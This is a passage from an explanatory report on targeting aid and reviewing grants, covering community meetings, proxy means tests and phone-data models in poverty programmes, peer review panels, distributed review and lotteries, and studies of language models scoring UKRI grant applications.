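The real hybrid made as many errors as the meeting, and villagers liked it much less. It was also the most expensive method, with administrative costs of $166 per village, compared with $146 for the formula and $65 for the meeting. The formula was supposed to limit favouritism, but there was hardly any. The order of the steps also did some harm, because if the meeting ranked a poor household as too well off for the shortlist, no surveyor visited it and the formula could not add it back.

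A hybrid can outperform the better of its two methods only if the other method adds something useful that the better one lacks. The villagers' most likely contribution was identifying the very poorest households. Alatas and colleagues therefore suggested a different hybrid, in which villagers add very poor households to the formula's list.

### Larger sums and a national programme

*Community Targeting at Scale* (Sumarto, Satriawan and colleagues, 2025) examined whether the results held when more money was involved. In 2010–11 the government randomly assigned villages to a formula or a meeting for a programme worth almost $1,000 to each family over six years. In 2020 it let villages across the country choose who would receive emergency pandemic aid, and more than eight million households received it. This time the villages ran the process without outside facilitators.

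Villagers again chose households that consumed more than those a formula would have chosen, by 10% in the high-stakes experiment and 13% in the pandemic programme, compared with about 6% in the original experiment. No village used a formula for the pandemic aid, so the researchers had to simulate one. The simulation makes the formula look better than it would have been in practice, because it used up-to-date information about assets, whereas the government had last surveyed households systematically in 2015. Villagers again favoured widows in both programmes. In the high-stakes experiment they were also happier with the meeting than with the formula, although this time they wanted to make about as many changes to the list under either method.

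The high-stakes meeting was also a kind of hybrid. Facilitators showed villagers the formula's choices for about 75% of the places, then let them add or remove names. Unlike in the earlier hybrid, villagers made the final decision, and the method kept much of the original meeting's popularity. But it still did worse than the formula when judged by households' consumption. The researchers also tried letting villagers add names but not remove them, much as Alatas and colleagues had suggested. The results were broadly similar, but poorer households had less of an advantage than when villagers could also remove names.

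### Togo's phone records

When Togo went into lockdown in April 2020, its government had no register of poor households and no time to build one. It launched an emergency cash programme called Novissi, which at first paid informal workers around the capital, identified by their occupations on the voter roll. The government then set out to reach the rural poor with the charity GiveDirectly. Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022) describe the decision aid they built for this in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*.

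It worked in two steps. First, wealth estimates based on satellite images identified the country's 100 poorest cantons, which are small administrative areas. Then the researchers surveyed 8,915 people by phone, matched their answers to records of their phone use, and trained a model to predict poverty from those records. They applied the model to everyone who registered. Because the phone survey did not measure consumption, the model predicted a proxy means test score, which captured only about 48% of the variation in consumption.

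The programme had enough money for the poorest 29% of people in these areas. The phone model missed 53% of those it should have included, while the alternatives available to Togo at the time would have missed 59% to 78%. With a full register of households' assets, an ordinary proxy means test would probably have done better. In a simulated national programme, with poverty judged by measured consumption, the proxy means test missed 37% of the poor and the phone model missed 50%. Paying farm workers missed 48%, so one question about occupation did slightly better than the machine learning.

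Many poor people dropped out before the model assessed them. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of those who tried succeeded, after four attempts on average. The model then accepted 47% of the poor. If these steps were independent, about 14% of poor people got through all three, and a perfect model would have raised this only to 29%.

This calculation leaves out people who had no phone or voter card. A 2018–19 survey found that in rural areas, 33% of women and 71% of men had a phone. Aiken and colleagues found that the model did not wrongly exclude women more often than men. But their check included only households with a phone number on record, so it left out women who could not register at all.

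### Phones, surveys and neighbours compared

The Togo study did not include village meetings. Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues (2025) made the first direct comparison of all three methods in southern Bangladesh, reported in *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection*. They measured the consumption of 5,006 households and calculated what share of the poorest 21% each method would select. A lottery would select 21% of them, the meeting 26%, the phone model 32% and the formula 52%. This was a best case for the formula because the researchers fitted it to fresh data from the same survey, though they tested it on different households.

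The Indonesian explanation for the meeting's errors doesn't fit Togo well. The formula matched how wealthy people felt compared with their neighbours better than the meeting did, and even the phone model did about as well as the meeting. It is also unclear whether the discussion helped. The average of neighbours' separate ratings had a rank correlation of 0.23 with consumption, compared with 0.15 for the meeting, but the correlation was only 0.03 when the researchers asked neighbours to rank households instead of rating them. People don't always prefer meetings, either. Aiken and colleagues cite an experiment in Niger in which people were more likely to see the formula as legitimate.

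In Bangladesh, combining the methods generally didn't improve much on the formula alone. The researchers tried both replacing some of the formula's choices with those of the phone model or the meeting and training models on several kinds of data at once.

Combining methods helped more in Afghanistan than in Bangladesh. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review, gives results for an Afghan programme aimed at the very poorest households. Each method's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen poor household as poorer than a randomly chosen household that is not poor, so guessing scores 0.5. Phone records scored 0.68, survey measures scored 0.71 to 0.73, and phone and survey data together scored 0.78. Combining them may have helped because they were about equally accurate. In Bangladesh, the formula was so much more accurate than the other methods that they had little to add.

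The phone model's main advantage is its low cost. A formula needs someone to visit every household, which cost $1.25 per household in Bangladesh and typically costs about $4. Screening one more phone user costs almost nothing. Assuming visits cost $4, Aiken and colleagues estimated that the phone model would do more good than the formula in programmes with less than $15 to spend per household screened, based on the Bangladesh results, or less than $51, based on the Togo results. Of 95 countries' cash assistance budgets, 10 were below the $15 threshold and 66 were above the $51 threshold.

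Phone records also predict long-term wealth better than current hardship. *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues, 2026) compared models in four countries. The correlation between predicted and actual asset wealth ranged from 0.20 in a rural Afghan province to 0.59 in Togo. For food security it was never above 0.17. This seriously limits the use of phone records in emergency aid, where the government often wants to know who is going hungry this month. The models also did worse in more uniform populations. In the two countries with national samples, Togo and Côte d'Ivoire, the correlation for wealth was 0.44 to 0.60 nationally but 0.32 to 0.37 among rural households.

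### Going out of date

In *Moving targets*, Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023) used ten years of surveys from four African countries to measure how quickly proxy means tests lose accuracy. The error rate averaged 42.4% with fresh data and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. About three quarters of the loss came from old information about households and the rest from old weights in the formula, so surveying households again matters more than refitting the formula. Programmes typically wait five to eight years between updates, but the researchers recommend one to three.

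The Bangladesh paper cites a later version of this work as reporting a loss of nine percentage points a year, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. If errors started at 42.4% and grew that fast, a programme for the poorest fifth would be no more accurate than a lottery after about four years.

Models that predict poverty from phone data can become outdated faster. In Togo, using a model or phone data about 18 months old reduced precision, the share of recipients who were actually poor, by 10% to 14%. That loss was nearly as large as the model's gain over choosing recipients by area.

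*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) describes a model trained on a 2018 survey in Haiti and a follow-up with 505 of the same people in 2021. The correlation between the model's predictions and people's wealth fell from 0.44 to 0.37. A model trained on the newer data reached only 0.32, so the old model's age can't fully explain the drop. Phone use may have become a weaker guide to wealth. More people were using apps such as WhatsApp, whose messages do not appear in the phone company's call and text records, and the pandemic had changed people's routines.

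Even a more sophisticated algorithm cannot detect that a family's income has collapsed if it uses only facts such as housing and schooling. As World Bank researchers explain on the bank's data blog, these barely change when income collapses. Even in normal times, machine learning is often only modestly better than standard formulas, according to *Poverty Targeting with Imperfect Information* (2025). In Bangladesh, an ordinary regression did slightly better than a more flexible machine learning method. Asking neighbours is more promising after a shock. Indonesia's pandemic programme told villages to look for poor households that had recently lost their income.

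### When people know the rule

People may manipulate a poverty score once they know how it works. In Colombia, households needed a low enough score to qualify for benefits such as subsidised health insurance. *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility* (Adriana Camacho and Emily Conover, 2011) examined several years of scores and found that a sharp jump appeared at the cut-off after the government gave local officials the formula, with far more households just inside the eligible range than just outside it. The jump was larger where mayoral elections were more competitive, which suggests that officials were changing scores to win votes.

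In Indonesia, people seem to have changed what they told a poverty census more than what they bought. *The (lack of) distortionary effects of proxy-means tests*, by Abhijit Banerjee, Rema Hanna and colleagues (2020), describes an experiment in which the government added a question about flat-screen televisions to the census in randomly chosen provinces. Six months later, households in those provinces reported owning fewer televisions than households elsewhere. But television sales had not fallen, and the difference in reported ownership later faded.

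How easily people can manipulate a phone model depends on its design. In Togo, Aiken and colleagues considered paying the people who spent least on calls and texts, but warned that people might learn to game this rule if the government used it repeatedly. A model with many inputs, such as the 1,578 used in Bangladesh, is harder to game because few people could work out what to change. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Daniel Björkegren, Joshua Blumenstock and Samsun Knight (2020) planned for manipulation. They estimated how hard it was for people in Kenya to change different kinds of phone use, and took this difficulty into account when choosing the model's weights. When people knew the rule, this model worked better than a standard one.

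Governments often keep their formulas secret instead. Secrecy makes manipulation harder, but it also means applicants can't spot mistakes or judge their chances, which Goldberg's published admissions formula let students do. A safer choice is to use inputs that are hard to fake. A tiled roof, for example, is harder to hide from a surveyor than a television. Research funders have a harder problem, because an applicant who learns that a model rewards certain wording can rewrite a proposal in an afternoon.

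## Research grant panels: what discussion adds to separate scores

The village studies left it unclear whether discussion improves a choice. In the Bangladesh study, the average of neighbours' separate ratings matched household consumption better than the meeting's results did, but their separate rankings matched it worse. Research funders also rely on meetings, and they have no consumption survey to check the results against. Whether discussion helps matters more at NIH now that its institutes can fund some applications that no panel has discussed.

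### What happens in the meeting

Three members of an NIH panel normally read each application closely, write a critique and score it before the meeting. At the meeting they state their scores and summarise their critiques before the chair opens the discussion to everyone. The three then announce final scores, which set a range. The other members vote privately, and anyone who votes outside the range is supposed to say so. In a panel of 12, nine of the votes in the final average come from people who did not review the application beforehand.

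If discussion corrects mistakes, panels that discuss the same applications should agree more afterwards than before. In 2012 Fogelholm and colleagues randomly assigned 30 reviewers to two panels that assessed the same 65 applications to the Academy of Finland. Discussion did not make the reviewers' evaluations more reliable, according to *Your comments are meaner than your score* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), which reports a similar test in the United States.

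The researchers recruited 42 experienced NIH reviewers, divided them into four panels and gave them cancer research applications from a pool of 25. The panel meetings were simulated because NIH keeps its real ones confidential, but most of the reviewers found them very similar or identical to real meetings. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance.

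| Agreement | Before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after | Whole panel, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

Three panels gave one application scores of 20, 29 and 50 on a scale from 10 (best) to 90, and the fourth panel removed it at triage.

Agreement within a panel rises partly because the announced range influences everyone's vote. The fall in agreement between panels is weak evidence that discussion makes panels disagree more. For the 12 applications that at least two panels discussed, the average gap between the panels' highest and lowest scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points. But a panel discussed an application only if its own reviewers had scored it fairly well, so the early scores in this comparison were bound to be similar. They would probably have spread out at any second scoring, even without discussion. Still,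 neither experiment found that discussion brought panels closer together, as it should if it corrects mistakes.

Reviewers for the EU's Marie Curie fellowships seem to agree more than grant reviewers usually do. About three experts score each proposal separately, then meet to agree on a score. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* reports that the separate scores were close to each other and to the score agreed at the meeting. If so, most of these meetings can't have changed the scores much.

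### Why reviewers disagree

In 2018 Pier's team reported no agreement among 43 reviewers who separately assessed the quality of 25 NIH applications. Even reviewers who listed similar numbers of strengths and weaknesses did not give similar scores.

This is less damning than it sounds, because all of the applications were good enough to win funding eventually, and the same amount of error in reviewers' scores makes similar applications harder to rank. In *Local versus global inter-rater reliability for evaluating the internal validity*, Erosheva, Martinková and Lee studied 72 applications to a biomedical programme, each with three reviewers. They estimated reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the applications. For a single reviewer, it was about 0.4 across all 72 applications. When they kept only the top-scoring applications, it was low and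 sometimes zero, although the reviewers and their scores were the same.

Averaging more reviews is one way to get a steadier score without a meeting. If a single review has reliability r, the average of k separate reviews has reliability

k·r / (1 + (k − 1)·r).

If one reviewer's score has a reliability of 0.37, the average of three reviewers' scores has a reliability of 0.64, and the average of ten has 0.85. A common standard for "good" reliability is 0.75. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026) point out in *Why do reviewers disagree?* that a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach that standard, given the single-reviewer values of 0.17 to 0.37 found in other studies. Adding reviewers does not correct a prejudice they all share, so a reliable score can still be wrong.

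Hesselberg and colleagues also analysed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders to find out why reviewers disagree. Only 3% of the variation in disagreement came from stable differences between reviewers. About 24% came from the applications, some of which divide reviewers more than others, and 55% remained unexplained. Reviewers chosen for their expertise in the subject disagreed slightly more than general panel members. The researchers expect clearer criteria to reduce disagreement only a little.

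### Do panels' scores predict results?

In the largest test of whether panels' scores are accurate, the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha in 2015 examined 137,215 research grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008. They used each application's percentile score, which ranks it against others that the same panel reviewed (0 is best). Grants that scored about ten points worse had 15% fewer citations, 7% fewer publications and 14% fewer patents building on the work. These differences remained after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's publication record, earlier grants and institution, so the panels seem to have known something that was not in the applicant's CV.

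In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because NIH now rarely funds anything worse. Within this group, scores accounted for about 1% of the variation in productivity. If one grant had above-median citations and another had below-median citations, choosing the one with the better score would identify the more cited grant 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest in productivity.

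Both analyses can be right. Citations vary so much from grant to grant that a score can predict them poorly for any one grant, even if better-scored grants get more citations on average. Li and Agha's estimate implies that funding the better-scored half of the top 20% would produce roughly 8% more citations than funding a random half. Whether that gain justifies the reviewers' time depends on how much the reviewing costs and how much the funder cares about citations.

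Li and Agha also found that the grants with scores worse than 50, about 1% of the total, did better than their scores suggested. NIH staff had funded these grants out of order, so the overrides seem to have been good decisions.

Neither analysis settles whether the discussion helped, because both used the score from after the meeting. Nobody has outcomes for the rejected applications either.

### The case for meeting

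Defenders of panels say that much of the benefit comes before the discussion starts. According to Oxley (2025), in *Meetings that matter*, reviewers read more carefully when they know they will have to defend their scores to colleagues, because they worry about their reputations. In the discussion, they then pool what they know and check each other's work. Oxley's study is exploratory, and she adds that the size of these benefits depends on the task. The experiments above, which compare scores before and after a meeting, cannot detect more careful reading, because the reviewers already knew about the meeting when they wrote their first scores.

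Discussion can lead reviewers to check their scores. In one of Pier and colleagues' panels, a reviewer who had given an application a 5 heard a colleague describe its strengths, said he had been too harsh, and changed his score to a 3, which is better on this scale. But the scores alone don't show whether a reviewer corrected a mistake or gave in to a confident colleague.

Panels also set shared standards. NIH leaves its reviewers to work out among themselves how an "exceptional" application differs from an "outstanding" one. Pier and colleagues counted 71 moments when panel members explained or challenged a score. In one of them, all three reviewers had settled on a 4 when the chair said this was very generous for an application with such serious problems. All three changed to a 5, and the application's final score was 50. Another panel gave the same application 30, so the standard was shared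 only within each panel. Percentile scores correct for a panel that is harsh on everything, but not for one that is harsh about a particular kind of weakness.

A panel that sees every application can balance a portfolio more easily than separate reviewers, who each read only a few and so cannot see that two of the best propose nearly the same experiment. But a panel can also favour familiar ideas. Oxley, in *Understanding conservatism in grant peer review*, notes signs that grant review puts novel proposals at a disadvantage, and she observed 75 panels to find out why.

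Finally, researchers may accept a decision more readily if they know that their peers argued about it. In The Transmitter's *Fear and loathing on study section*, an NIH panel member calls the system mostly effective and worth fighting for, and describes panels as one of the few places where scientists from different fields discuss such questions. Reviewers surveyed by Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues (2020) also viewed their panels' discussions favourably, but nearly a third thought that the chair had not guided the discussion and limited bias well. Both sources report the views of panel members, whose satisfaction is weak evidence that discussion improved their choices. The same was true of the villagers in the Indonesian experiment, who liked their meetings.

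Having to justify a score aloud might also discourage favouritism. Peterson and Husu (2023), who interviewed 22 panellists and staff at a Swedish funder, concluded that meetings can both disrupt and reproduce bias. International panels put more distance between reviewers and applicants, but *Peer review across borders* warns that the panels' diversity can make it harder to agree on standards.

### Applicants as reviewers

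In distributed peer review, applicants review other applications to the same call, and the funder combines their scores without a meeting. ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, has used it for most proposals since 2021. ALMA awards observing time rather than money, and it gets about seven times as many requests as it can meet. The main aim was to reduce each reviewer's workload, according to *Analysis of the ALMA Cycle 8 Distributed Peer Review Process* (2022). Members of ALMA's old panels had about 100 proposals each.

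ALMA now has each applicant team name a reviewer, who ranks ten proposals from best to worst. An algorithm matches proposals to reviewers' expertise, and ALMA rejects the proposal of any team whose reviewer fails to finish. Reviewers can then read each other's anonymous comments and change their rankings, but they changed only 6.5% of the rankings.

*Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026) compared eight rounds of panel review with five of distributed review, covering more than 20,000 proposals. The broad patterns were similar. Proposals from Europe and North America ranked above average in both systems, and there was no clear difference between men and women. The most experienced applicants lost much of their advantage, but ALMA started hiding applicants' names at the same time, which could explain the change.

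Removing the discussion did not narrow the range of subjects among the top-ranked proposals, either. In both systems, the best-ranked 15% of proposals covered 87% of the subject keywords applicants used. This is some evidence against the portfolio argument, at least for breadth of subject.

Individual reviewers' rankings varied widely. About 26% of proposals were one reviewer's favourite and another's last choice, compared with about 41% if the rankings had been random, so the reviewers agreed somewhat, but not much. Panellists' rankings were also widely spread before they met, and discussion only partly reduced the spread. The wide spread before the meeting gives little support to the idea that expecting to meet makes reviewers more consistent, although ALMA's panellists also had ten times as much to read.

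The comparison was not an experiment, and similar overall patterns do not mean that the same proposals would have won. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research funder, tested this by putting the same social science proposals through both systems. *Could Distributed Peer Review Better Decide Grant Funding?* (Benson Marshall, Butters and colleagues, 2025) reports that distributed review chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, with only three in common. The two systems overlapped more on which proposals were worth considering, since nine of the ten chosen by distributed review had made the panel's shortlist.

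Two panels might not have had many more than three choices in common, so the small overlap does not necessarily count against distributed review. The psychologist Tom Stafford, who worked on the trial, cites Dutch research in which two panels judging the same proposals agreed only a little more than chance would predict. His *Distributed Peer Review* adds that a second round of distributed review would also have been very unlikely to pick the same winners.

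The new system took six weeks instead of 13 or 14, but it didn't save researchers any work. Each proposal received a median of about 12 hours of reviewing, compared with 45 minutes to four hours from the panel. Applicants could have marked down their rivals, but the trial's analysts found no sign of this, and the foundation discarded outlying scores as a precaution. A funder can also split applicants into two pools that review each other's proposals, so that nobody scores a direct competitor.

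UK Research and Innovation, the main public research funder in Britain, has tried distributed review on fellowships in the social science of AI. Stafford thinks the method suits calls like this, where applicants know enough to judge one another's proposals. In a call open to every subject, there might be nobody qualified to review a proposal from the only expert on Egyptian hieroglyphics.

### Drawing lots

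In a partial lottery, reviewers remove weak applications, and a random draw decides among the rest. Fang and colleagues proposed one for NIH's top 20% of applications and noted that New Zealand's Health Research Council already used a lottery for its Explorer Grants. Pier and her co-authors recommended something similar after their 2018 paper, according to University of Wisconsin–Madison's *No Agreement Among Reviewers of Grant Applications*.

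Fang and colleagues base their case for a lottery on how poorly scores separate good applications, not on a comparison of what lottery winners and panel winners went on to achieve. Their results also suggest a narrower lottery than they proposed. Grants with scores of 2 or better produced more citations, so NIH could fund those outright and draw lots for the rest. A funder could decide which applications to put in the draw by estimating how uncertain each one's rank is. Heyard, Ott and colleagues, in *A Bayesian Approach to Reduce Bias*, developed a ranking method for the Swiss National Science Foundation that accounts for this uncertainty.

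Stafford accepts that luck plays a large part in who gets funded but thinks improving review is as reasonable a response as giving up on it. He suspects that reviewers disagree mostly because they apply different standards, and that training and clearer instructions could help a lot. The Norwegian data suggest that this is optimistic.

A lottery also gives research funders a comparison group they otherwise lack. If 25 good applications enter a draw for 10 grants, the 15 losers differ from the winners only by chance, so over several rounds the funder could measure what its money achieves.

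### Which parts of the job are well defined

A mechanical rule can average the votes and, if the funder sets each field's share in advance, also spread awards across fields. ALMA adjusts its rankings by scientific category, so no field gains from having generous reviewers.

Forecasting citations nearly passes the four tests. Anyone can count citations and compare them within a field and year, and NIH has decades of past grants to set the weights from. A formula might forecast citations well, but it should probably include the panel's score, which predicted citations even after Li and Agha accounted for the applicant's record. However, citations are only a stand-in for the real goals of better health or new knowledge.

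Identifying hopeless applications is a better-defined task than identifying the best ones. *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding* compared pairs of reviewers and found that they agreed on whether an application deserved funding for 81–82% of the poorer applications, but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Chance explains some of this gap, since two strict reviewers will often reject the same application. Stafford suggests asking reviewers only to identify projects that cannot work, perhaps the bottom 10%. This task still fails the fourth test, because a funder rarely learns whether a rejected project would have worked.

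Choosing among the strongest applications fails almost every test, because the benefits may take decades to appear, people disagree about which benefits matter, and there is no common unit for comparing a study of medieval medicine with one in immunology. NIH reviewers also decide for themselves how much weight to give each criterion. When a panel argues over two such applications, it is partly setting priorities, and another panel could reasonably set different ones.

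## UK research councils: language model scores against reviewers' scores

Averaging more separate reviews makes a grant score more reliable, but reviewers are scarce. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (Sandström and Thelwall, 2026) reports that researchers turn down about nine in ten of UKRI's requests for reviews. An LLM is an appealing extra reviewer because it can score any number of applications for very little money. Whether it would help depends on how closely its scores match the reviewers' and whether it makes different mistakes from theirs.

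The main evidence comes from *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (Thelwall, Pride and colleagues, September 2026). The study used LLMs to score 2,267 applications to two UKRI research councils, the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the Economic and Social Research Council (ESRC). The applications came from four 2023 calls in which researchers could propose any topic in the council's field.

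### How the test worked

Grant applications are confidential, so UKRI kept them in a secure computing environment with no internet access, where only its own technical staff could install software. The leading commercial models run on their developers' servers, so the researchers could not use them and instead used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run offline. They tested four sizes of Google's Gemma 3, the largest with 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and mid-sized versions of DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.

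The models also had less information than the reviewers, because UKRI supplied only the "vision" and "approach" sections of each application. The prompts still included the team, costs, ethics and data handling as criteria, because reviewers had used them and the approach section might contain relevant information. Thelwall and colleagues therefore regard their results as conservative.

An LLM's answers are partly random, so it may give the same proposal a 4 on one occasion and a 5 on the next. The researchers wrote a short and a long version of the main instructions and five wordings of the request, which made ten prompts, and averaged the ten scores. (The DeepSeek and Qwen models ran slowly and got only the five long prompts.)

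Even after averaging, the language models' scores were too high and too close together. In one EPSRC call, reviewers' scores averaged 4.37 out of 6 with a standard deviation of 0.82, while the largest Gemma model's averaged 4.70 with a standard deviation of 0.29. Thelwall and colleagues therefore compared rankings instead of scores. A funder that averaged the model's raw scores with the reviewers' would give the model only about a third of a reviewer's influence.

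### Agreement with reviewers and panellists

The largest Gemma model did best. These are its average rank correlations over the four calls:

| Correlation between | Reviewers | Panellists |
|---|---|---|
| The model and the experts' average | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| The model and an individual expert | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| One expert and another | 0.24 | 0.38 |

It would be easy to compare the 0.26 with the 0.24 and conclude that the model agrees with reviewers better than they agree with each other. But an average is easier to match than one person's score, because the reviewers' individual errors partly cancel out. If a rater has a correlation of c with each reviewer, and the reviewers have a correlation of r with each other, the rater's correlation with the average of k reviewers is

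c·√(k / (1 + (k − 1)·r)).

With c = 0.186 (the unrounded figure for the model), r = 0.24 and three reviewers, this gives 0.26, which matches the study's result. A fourth human reviewer, with c = 0.24, would have a correlation of 0.34 with the average of the other three. A fair comparison is therefore 0.26 against 0.34 for correlation with the average of three reviewers, or 0.19 against 0.24 for correlation with a single reviewer. The model's correlation is lower than a human reviewer's in both cases.

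Thelwall and colleagues also measured agreement with Kendall's tau, another rank correlation. Tau is the share of proposal pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the rankings agree on (1 + tau)/2 of the pairs. Tau was between 0.15 and 0.22 in the four calls, so the model picked the proposal that reviewers preferred in 57% to 61% of pairs. Chance would give 50%, and a fourth reviewer would reach about 62% if scores follow a bell curve. The model probably does better when reviewers rated one proposal far above the other, and worse on close pairs, which matter most near the funding cut-off.

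The model looks much worse when compared with the panellists, but that comparison is less fair. UKRI's panellists see the reviewers' scores and comments before giving their own first scores, so some of their agreement comes from having read the same reviews, which the model did not see. The panellists also scored only the applications that reviewers had rated well enough to shortlist, and similar applications are harder for any rater to rank. The panels' final scores were not available, so the study cannot show whether discussion moved panellists closer to the model or further from it.

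Thelwall and colleagues suggest using LLMs to pick out the weakest proposals, with people making the decisions. The "la Caixa" Foundation already does something similar. Assuming bell curves again, with a correlation of 0.26, removing the fifth of proposals that the model ranked lowest would remove about 9% of the reviewers' top tenth. Removing a fifth at random would remove 20% of them, and using one extra reviewer's ranking instead would remove about 7%. The people checking the model's rejections would need to rescue most of that 9%.

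### What one more rater adds

The previous section's formula for the reliability of averaged reviews is the Spearman-Brown formula. It treats each review as a shared judgement plus the reviewer's own error. As more reviews are averaged, the errors partly cancel and the shared judgement makes up more of the result. With the study's r of 0.24, the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.49, rising to 0.56 with four and 0.76 with ten, so each extra reviewer adds less than the one before.

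The formula seems to work on real data. Wonkhe's *Metascience comes of age* quotes results from the UK Metascience Unit, which runs experiments on research funding. In those results, reliability rose from 0.4 with three reviewers to 0.7 with nine, close to the 0.67 that the formula predicts when starting from 0.4.

The same reasoning gives a rough idea of what the Gemma model could add. The correlation between an average score and the reviewers' consensus (the average that a very large number of reviewers would give) is the square root of the average score's reliability. The table is for a funder that puts all the scores on a common scale and weights them equally.

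| Scores averaged | Correlation with the consensus |
|---|---|
| Two reviewers | 0.62 |
| Two reviewers and the model | 0.66 |
| Three reviewers | 0.70 |
| Three reviewers and the model | 0.72 |
| Four reviewers | 0.75 |

The model improves accuracy about half as much as another reviewer would. Thelwall and colleagues suggest that an LLM might replace one reviewer. On these figures, replacing the third reviewer would lose a little accuracy, which a funder might accept in return for a third less reviewing. Adding the model to three reviewers would gain a little accuracy at almost no cost. Both conclusions assume that the consensus is right, and it could be wrong.

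A funder cannot get the benefit of ten reviewers by running one model ten times. The Spearman-Brown formula applies only if the raters' errors are independent, and a model repeats many of its errors. If Gemma overrates proposals that use fashionable terms, it will probably do so under all ten prompts, and averaging the scores will not remove the error.

If two runs of a model have a correlation of 0.8 with each other, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the average of ten runs a reliability of 0.98. This only means that another ten runs would produce nearly the same ranking. Averaging any number of runs can multiply the model's correlation with reviewers' scores by at most 1/√0.8, or 1.12. For human reviewers whose scores have a correlation of 0.24 with each other, the limit is 1/√0.24, or about 2. In the UKRI study, the model's correlation with reviewers was 0.24 with five prompts and 0.26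 with ten.

Using several models helps only if their errors differ. Sandström and Thelwall found that LLMs agreed more with each other (0.34 on average) than with experts (0.22), which suggests that the models share some errors. Averaging the scores of any number of such models would raise agreement with experts to 0.38 at most.

A reviewer who dislikes a certain method harms only the few proposals they read, while a model with the same bias harms every proposal that uses the method. Thelwall and colleagues also worry that a commercial developer's political priorities could influence scores in sensitive fields, such as research on gender identity. But a single model applies much the same standard to everyone, so an applicant's chances depend less on getting a harsh reviewer.

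### Why agreement differs between calls

Sandström and Thelwall compared language models' scores with experts' scores for 142 postdoctoral fellowship applications from the Swedish Medical Research Council's 1994 round. The applications are available because Sweden gives the public access to official documents. The highest correlation was 0.33, from the largest Gemma model when it read only titles and summaries. Full proposals gave a correlation of 0.24. A summary doesn't contain enough information to judge a project properly, so they describe the scores as guesses based on patterns.

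Human panels agreed with each other much more closely, with a correlation of 0.62 on the 26 proposals that two panels had scored, although with so few proposals the true figure could be from about 0.3 to 0.8. Fellowships depend heavily on the applicant, and in a field as small as Swedish medicine, reviewers may have known things about the applicants that were not in the file. The researchers had also removed personal information before the models read the proposals.

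Christine Wennerås and Agnes Wold analysed the same Swedish applications in a 1997 paper and found that women had to be substantially more productive than men to get comparable scores from the reviewers. A model that matched the reviewers perfectly would have reproduced this bias, so a lower correlation is not entirely a failing of the model.

The highest correlations come from a physics facility that awards experimental time instead of money. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) studied proposals for three instruments at a neutron source at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. They had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare every pair of proposals competing for the same instrument in the same round. For 50 proposals, the 1,225 comparisons would cost about $6 at the prices they used. They estimate that three human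 reviews of each proposal would cost about $8,000.

They turned the comparisons into a ranking with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each proposal a strength s and sets the chance that proposal i beats proposal j at sᵢ/(sᵢ + sⱼ). They found the strengths that best fitted the results. The correlations with the reviewers' rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 and were typically around 0.6.

These figures somewhat overstate the agreement, because Ding and colleagues used the LLM's ranking to break ties in the reviewers' scores and the reviewers' scores to break ties in the LLM's ranking. The wide range is probably partly due to chance, since a typical round for one instrument had only 30 to 50 proposals. With 40 proposals and a true correlation of 0.6, chance alone would often produce correlations anywhere from 0.35 to 0.77.

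Ding and colleagues also checked the rankings against later publications from the accepted proposals. Their measure is 1 if all the publications came from the top-ranked proposal and 0.5 if they came, on average, from the middle of the ranking. For one instrument, the LLM scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47, so the LLM was no worse than the reviewers at predicting publications, but neither predicted them well.

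Even so, there are good reasons to expect more agreement at Oak Ridge than at UKRI. The Oak Ridge proposals all involved the same instrument, and the LLM was instructed to concentrate on scientific merit and assume that staff had already checked feasibility. In an open ESRC call, projects from across the social sciences compete, and reviewers may have quite different ideas about which topics and methods matter.

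Disagreement among reviewers also limits how closely a model's scores can match theirs. If a model ranked proposals exactly as the consensus would, its correlation with the average of three UKRI reviewers' scores would still be only 0.70, because that average includes the reviewers' own errors. EPSRC reviewers agreed with each other more than ESRC reviewers did, and the Gemma model's correlations were also slightly higher for EPSRC. But the Oak Ridge study also used a different LLM and method, so it is unclear how much of its advantage came from the kind of funding call.

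### Planted defects and simulated panels

Comparing a model with reviewers cannot show which is right when they disagree. Thorne, James and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, avoided this problem by planting defects in six computer science proposals to EPSRC. They made 42 kinds of damaging change, such as inflating the budget, removing key staff or deleting the explanations of abbreviations, and checked whether reviews written by a small open-weight model from OpenAI criticised the defect or its consequences.

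The reviews identified only 21% of the defects. The rate was highest, at 41%, when the researchers had altered the funder's description of the call so that the proposal no longer fitted it. The reviews identified just 6% of the defects in clarity and none of the missing explanations of abbreviations, perhaps because LLMs are good at working out the meaning of unclear passages that might confuse a human reviewer from a neighbouring field. The experiment did not measure how many of the defects human reviewers would have identified, so they might have done better or worse.

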